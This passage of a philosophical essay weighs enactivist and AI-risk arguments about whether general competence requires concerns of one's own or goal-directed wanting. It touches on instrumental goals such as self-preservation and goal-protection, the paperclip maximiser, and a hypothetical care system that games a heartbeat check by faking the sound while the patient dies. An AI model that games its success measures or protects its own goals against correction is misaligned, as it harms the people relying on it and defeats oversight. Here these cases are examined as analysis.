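Jaeger counts setting one's own goals as part of general intelligence, which makes his conclusion partly a matter of definition. He also thinks only three of the seven abilities he lists (reasoning, problem solving and some kinds of learning) can be formalized. On his view, an algorithm therefore lacks more than half of general intelligence, regardless of how it performs on tests.

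Other definitions seem to have the same fault. In *The Start Button Problem*, Calderonio (2025) collects several and finds that they treat general intelligence as something a system shows by acting, so that building it would mean building artificial agency. The best known is by the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who say that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

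The word "agent" does less work there than it seems to. In Legg and Hutter's mathematics, an agent is anything that receives observations and rewards and produces actions. Its intelligence is

Υ = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*μ*),

where the sum covers every computable environment *μ* with suitably limited rewards. *V*(*μ*) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, and *K*(*μ*) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Simple environments therefore count for more: one that takes 11 bits to describe counts half as much as one that takes 10.

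In Legg and Hutter's definition, rewards come from the environment, so the agent doesn't need any concerns of its own. The definition therefore doesn't support the enactivist argument. It does come close to implying the AI-risk theorists' conclusion, because a system with a high score collects rewards in an enormous variety of circumstances, which is close to bringing about the same outcome from many starting points.

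Cannon, in *An Enactive Approach to Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that definitions of this kind also omit the ability to work out what the problem is, because they take the problem as given and measure how well the system solves it. An enactivist could say that they exclude the very part of intelligence that requires caring. This is a fair complaint about Legg and Hutter's definition, but it doesn't apply to general competence, which includes finding the problem and leaves open what that requires.

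Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), who are developing the Scientist AI at the research organisation LawZero, define agency in terms of intelligence instead of the other way round. For them, agency consists of affordances (a system's opportunities to act), goal-directedness and intelligence, each of which comes in degrees. They hope to increase intelligence while limiting the other two. Their definition leaves this possible but doesn't show that it will work.

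Soares's claim that the link is almost a tautology has a different problem. He writes that success at long tasks without more wanting would be "a contradiction—or at least an extreme surprise". These are very different, because only a surprise could ever be observed.

In the discussion under Soares's post *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting*, one reader asked for predictions that could prove him wrong and offered a rival one. The reader expected AI to manage long tasks, such as writing a novel with foreshadowing, without having goals that carry over from one situation to another. The reader also gave a 70% chance that by December 2025, AI could write novels that raters preferred to a random novel from an American bookshop at least half the time. Someone replied that this left out the disputed question of whether such an AI would still be like a tool, and that nobody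 yet knew how to measure that.

Both readers were right. AI-risk theorists should make predictions, but their predictions have to be about lasting goals, which the definition of wanting doesn't imply.

### Does one conditional imply the other?

The camps could still support each other if one conclusion followed from the other. The relation between them depends on a bridging claim.

1. If a system is generally competent, it has concerns of its own. (The enactivist conditional.)
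2. If a system has concerns of its own, it wants something in the behaviourist sense. (The bridge.)
3. So if a system is generally competent, it wants something in the behaviourist sense. (The AI-risk conditional.)

The argument is valid, so anyone who accepts the enactivist conditional and the bridge must accept the AI-risk conditional too. The reverse argument would need a bridge from behaviourist wanting to concerns of one's own, and the chess engine is a counterexample because it has the first without the second.

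Spivak, a mathematician at the Topos Institute who is on the caring side of the debate, agrees. In *Who cares about a computation?* (2026), he says that computers can now "doggedly pursue some goal despite setbacks" if people set them to it, but that they don't care about anything. He compares a computer to a wire that conducts current but supplies no voltage.

The bridge doesn't hold for everything that has concerns of its own. A fish on the deck of a boat has such concerns, but it can do almost nothing to get back to the water. The argument needs the bridge to hold only for generally competent systems, though, and a generally competent system with concerns of its own would presumably be good at looking after them.

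Concerns can also be too brief to produce much persistence. One of Soares's readers observed that many human wants come and go without people trying to preserve them, much as an apple pie business might open while pies are profitable and close when they aren't. Another reader answered that the owner probably opened the business for money, status or family, and that those wants last. This seems right about most businesses, but it is less clear that every passing interest serves a lasting one.

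Di Paolo's robot is a good test of the link between the two arguments because it is so unreliable. Whether it is hot, low on energy or out of practice, it acts to keep itself in working order, so it wants to stay in working order in the behaviourist sense.

A robot that has to maintain itself needn't want to do anything people ask of it. Suppose the hospital tells it on Monday to find out why infections have doubled. It may work until it overheats, put the job off until Tuesday and by then have lost interest. The enactivist argument still supports the AI-risk conditional, because the robot wants *something*, and strictly speaking the conditional requires no more. But the planning argument reached a more specific conclusion, that a system able to finish long tasks keeps returning to the target of the task. The robot's need to maintain itself doesn't guarantee that. Enactivists could add that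 a generally competent robot would also have learned to care about its work, as nurses do, but that is a further claim.

Caring for someone else complicates the relation between the two arguments. Spivak describes caring about a thing as seeing a possibility for it and staying faithful to that possibility beyond any particular "model, measurement, or goal". If a computer's instructions for looking after a patient define success as detecting a heartbeat, it could succeed by installing a device that plays the sound of one while the patient dies. A person who cared would realise that the sound no longer showed whether the patient was alive, and would rush to check on the patient.

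Someone who watched the patient would see that the carer had been persistent all along, even though she seemed to abandon her stated goal. So caring does imply behaviourist wanting here, provided the observer looks at the right outcome. But Omohundro and Bostrom expect a capable agent to protect its final goals from change, whereas Spivak's carer keeps revising her goals to suit the patient. An AI-risk theorist would say that the patient's welfare is her final goal and the heartbeat was only a means. Spivak would probably answer that the carer couldn't write that final goal down, and that any version she did write down might need revising too.

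The implication also depends on how strict each claim is. Suppose nine of ten generally competent systems have concerns of their own. If everything with such concerns wants something, at least nine of the ten want something. But if only 90 of the 100 systems with such concerns want something, the nine could all be among the ten exceptions, and possibly none of the generally competent systems would want anything. The conclusion therefore does not follow if systems with concerns of their own only typically want something.

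### Accepting help from the enactivists

An AI-risk theorist might accept the enactivist conditional because it implies her own. But enactivists also say that no digital system has concerns of its own, and together these two claims imply that no digital system will be generally competent. Her conditional would still be true of digital systems, but only vacuously, because none would meet its condition.

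The enactivist argument would then reduce the danger she is warning about. Suppose she is certain that digital systems can't have concerns of their own and thinks the enactivist conditional has a 50% chance of being true. She can then give digital systems at most a 50% chance of ever becoming generally competent. If a better enactivist argument raises her confidence in the conditional to 75%, that limit falls to 25%.

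She could avoid this by denying that machines must lack concerns, and some people on the other side would accept that. Di Paolo told Quanta Magazine that a "free artifact", as free as an animal, was "not inconceivable". Spivak bets that people will invent machines that care, which he calls "careputers", and thinks that they could in principle run as computations. One example is an AI responsible for the servers it runs on. The servers' decay would have to bother the AI, beyond just being monitored, and repairing them would have to be the easiest way to stop the bother, easier than switching off the signal. Spivak doesn't know how to specify this and suspects that it is the hard part.

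On this version, the enactivist conditional supports a warning, since anyone who built a generally competent machine would have built one with concerns of its own. But the warning is about machines that nobody knows how to design, and it has little bearing on language-model agents, which Spivak says do a poor job unless a person keeps watching them.

The AI-risk theorist can also avoid the problem by not appealing to *general* competence. A system that can complete months of assigned work, but nothing more open-ended, would still have to get past obstacles and return to its target. The planning argument applies to it directly, and enactivists needn't object, since they already accept that algorithms can do very well at tasks somebody has defined. Such a system might also be dangerous. The AI-risk argument therefore needs no support from the enactivists in the cases where it is most secure,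 and their conditional doesn't apply to those cases.

### When does agreement count as evidence?

An argument favours a claim 3 to 1 if arguments that good turn up three times as often for true claims as for false ones. Suppose there are 160 claims, 80 true and 80 false, and an argument that good exists for 60 of the true claims and 20 of the false ones. Before we hear the argument for one of these claims, the odds that the claim is true are even. Afterwards they are 60 to 20, or 3 to 1, which is a probability of 75%.

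Suppose a second argument is equally good and independent of the first. Of the 60 true claims with the first argument, three-quarters (45) also have the second, as do a quarter (5) of the 20 false ones. The odds that a claim with both arguments is true are therefore 45 to 5, or 9 to 1, which is a probability of 90%.

If the second argument only restates the first, it accompanies the same 60 true claims and 20 false ones, so the odds stay at 3 to 1 however many people repeat it. Partly independent arguments fall in between. If the second argument accompanied the first for 50 of the 60 true claims and 10 of the 20 false ones, the odds would be 5 to 1, a probability of about 83%.

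The enactivist and AI-risk arguments could share a mistake even though they look quite independent. The enactivist argument draws on Kant, Jonas and the biology of cells, and the AI-risk argument draws on economics and computer science. Their supporters seldom read each other and are usually unimpressed when they do. But people who reason separately can still make the same mistake if they start from the same faulty information, like two doctors who diagnose a patient from one contaminated blood sample.

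Both camps start from the premise that nobody can specify an open-ended world in advance, and both learned what general competence looks like from humans and other animals. Evolution gave humans general competence together with bodies that can die, things that matter to them and aims that they pursue for years. If general competence can come without the rest, studying humans would mislead both camps in the same way.

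The two camps' hostility to each other also gives little reason to trust their agreement that general competence requires agency. An admission is convincing when it hurts the side making it, as when a defence witness admits that the accused was at the scene. Neither camp is making that kind of admission, because each needs the claim for its own conclusion.

The two arguments also support different claims, so their odds can't be multiplied. If one argument favours "competence needs concerns of its own" 3 to 1 and the other favours "competence needs behaviourist wanting" 3 to 1, neither claim gets odds of 9 to 1. If the bridge between them holds, the claim about concerns implies the claim about wanting, but this guarantees only that the claim about wanting is at least as probable as the claim about concerns.

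Evidence for the enactivist claim can even lower the probability of the AI-risk claim. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that general competence requires concerns of one's own, and therefore wanting too. She thinks there is a 60% chance that it requires only wanting and a 20% chance that it requires neither. She therefore thinks there is an 80% chance that it requires wanting.

Researchers then find that making AI systems more persistent doesn't help them recognise what is relevant. She would have given this result a probability of 0.9 if competence required concerns, since persistence alone would not be enough, 0.9 if it required neither concerns nor wanting, and 0.3 if it required only wanting. Multiplying each possibility's starting probability by the matching figure gives 0.18 in all three cases, so each now has a one-third chance. The enactivist claim has risen from 20% to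 33%, and the claim that competence requires wanting has fallen from 80% to 67%.

The two arguments share one claim, that a system facing an open-ended problem needs some target by which to correct itself. Enactivists reach it by asking how a being finds out that its sense of relevance is out of date, and Soares by asking how a planner gets past surprises. These questions are nearly the same, since in both cases the system has to notice that it hasn't yet got what it was after. The second argument therefore adds some support to the first, but the combined odds should be much closer to 3 to 1 than to 9 to 1.

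### Attempts to join the traditions

A few writers have tried to use ideas from both sides. Cannon accepts the AI-risk theorists' worry that a machine might solve its assigned problem in a disastrous way, such as dealing with climate change by getting rid of people. Stuart Russell proposes building machines that aim only to satisfy human preferences, start out uncertain what those are, and learn about them from what people do. Cannon thinks this still leaves the designer to specify an objective, only at a higher level, and that it might make the machine cautious without making it understand.

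As an alternative, Cannon suggests "ontological alignment", which means making AI as much like humans as possible, including by giving it a body, a social environment and a precarious existence. Cannon argues that what an entity values depends on what is relevant to it, which depends on the kind of being it is, so AI and humans would share values if they were similar kinds of being.

Similar beings may understand each other better, but their concerns can still conflict, especially when each is concerned with its own survival. Two castaways with one coconut, for example, are the same kind of being and agree completely about what is relevant, but each wants to eat it. Cannon admits that similarity guarantees nothing, and mentions that humans have built nuclear weapons to use against each other. He also expects a trade-off, because an AI that became more like a person would lose the advantages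 of a tireless machine.

Kapelko (2026), in *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments*, brings autopoiesis into a definition of agency meant for AI safety. An agent maintains itself by balancing curiosity, which improves its predictions, against empowerment, which is its control over what it will sense. Kapelko writes this as a quantity that the agent minimises:

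*A* = *α* × curiosity + *β* × empowerment + *γ* × mesa.

The Greek letters are weights, and the last term stands for the goals of any optimisers that have formed inside the system. Kapelko then goes through a list of instrumental goals and finds that each fits under curiosity, empowerment or both. Acquiring resources, for example, counts as empowerment, and self-preservation as both.

This would connect the two camps, because the AI-risk theorists' instrumental goals would be things a self-maintaining system does anyway. But the formula has a sign error. The empowerment term measures how much control the agent has, so with a positive weight, an agent that minimised the formula would seek as little control as possible. The robot on the tiled floor would head for a corner, or break down, which would leave it with even less control.

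A more serious problem is that the formula doesn't mention self-production. A program that engineers maintained and backed up every night could score as well as a cell, so the definition uses the enactivists' word without their condition. Kapelko concedes that it rests on "rather weak formal grounds". He also argues that training is likely to produce agents because agentic functions are smooth and therefore easy to learn, but many functions unrelated to agency are smooth too.

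The philosopher B. Scot Rousse, a former student of Dreyfus, has brought the phenomenological tradition to AI-safety researchers. In June 2026, he presented work on care at the annual workshop of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Russell founded. In *Care at the Edge of Automation*, Rousse (2025) reinterprets Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that turns the whole planet into paperclips, as a picture of optimisation without care, and also of a society that values efficiency and forgets what efficiency is for.

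In *AI's Indifferent Intelligence* (2026), Rousse divides care into four capacities: noticing what calls for attention, putting it into words, committing oneself to it and coordinating with others to look after it. Alignment then becomes a question of whether AI strengthens or weakens these capacities in people. An AI on the hospital ward could find the source of every infection but leave the nurses less able to notice infections themselves. That would be a loss even if the AI never disobeyed anyone. It might also eventually make the AI worse at its work, if the AI had learned what was relevant from records of what attentive nurses noticed.

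Cannon and Rousse have given up the claim that competence requires caring. Cannon fears a machine that is very good at solving problems but doesn't understand which ones matter. Rousse describes current AI as achieving "astonishing things" while remaining indifferent to them. Spivak gives up the claim only in part, holding that good work takes both intelligence and care, but the care can come from the person using the machine. All three keep the phenomenologists' account of caring and use it to explain why competent machines might be dangerous. Jaeger uses a similar account to argue that such machines won't exist.

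Their approach raises the question of whether people should build machines that care. Rousse's friend Blake Elias pointed out to Rousse in July 2026 that a machine with a real capacity for care might not care about the same things as people, or about people at all. AI-risk theorists would call this the alignment problem. The castaways pose a problem for Cannon's answer, which is to make the machine more like a human. Rousse suggests designing AI to support human caring, which doesn't require the machine to care about anything. On the ward, the AI could show the nurses which details had led it to single out the drain, so that they would know what to look for next time.
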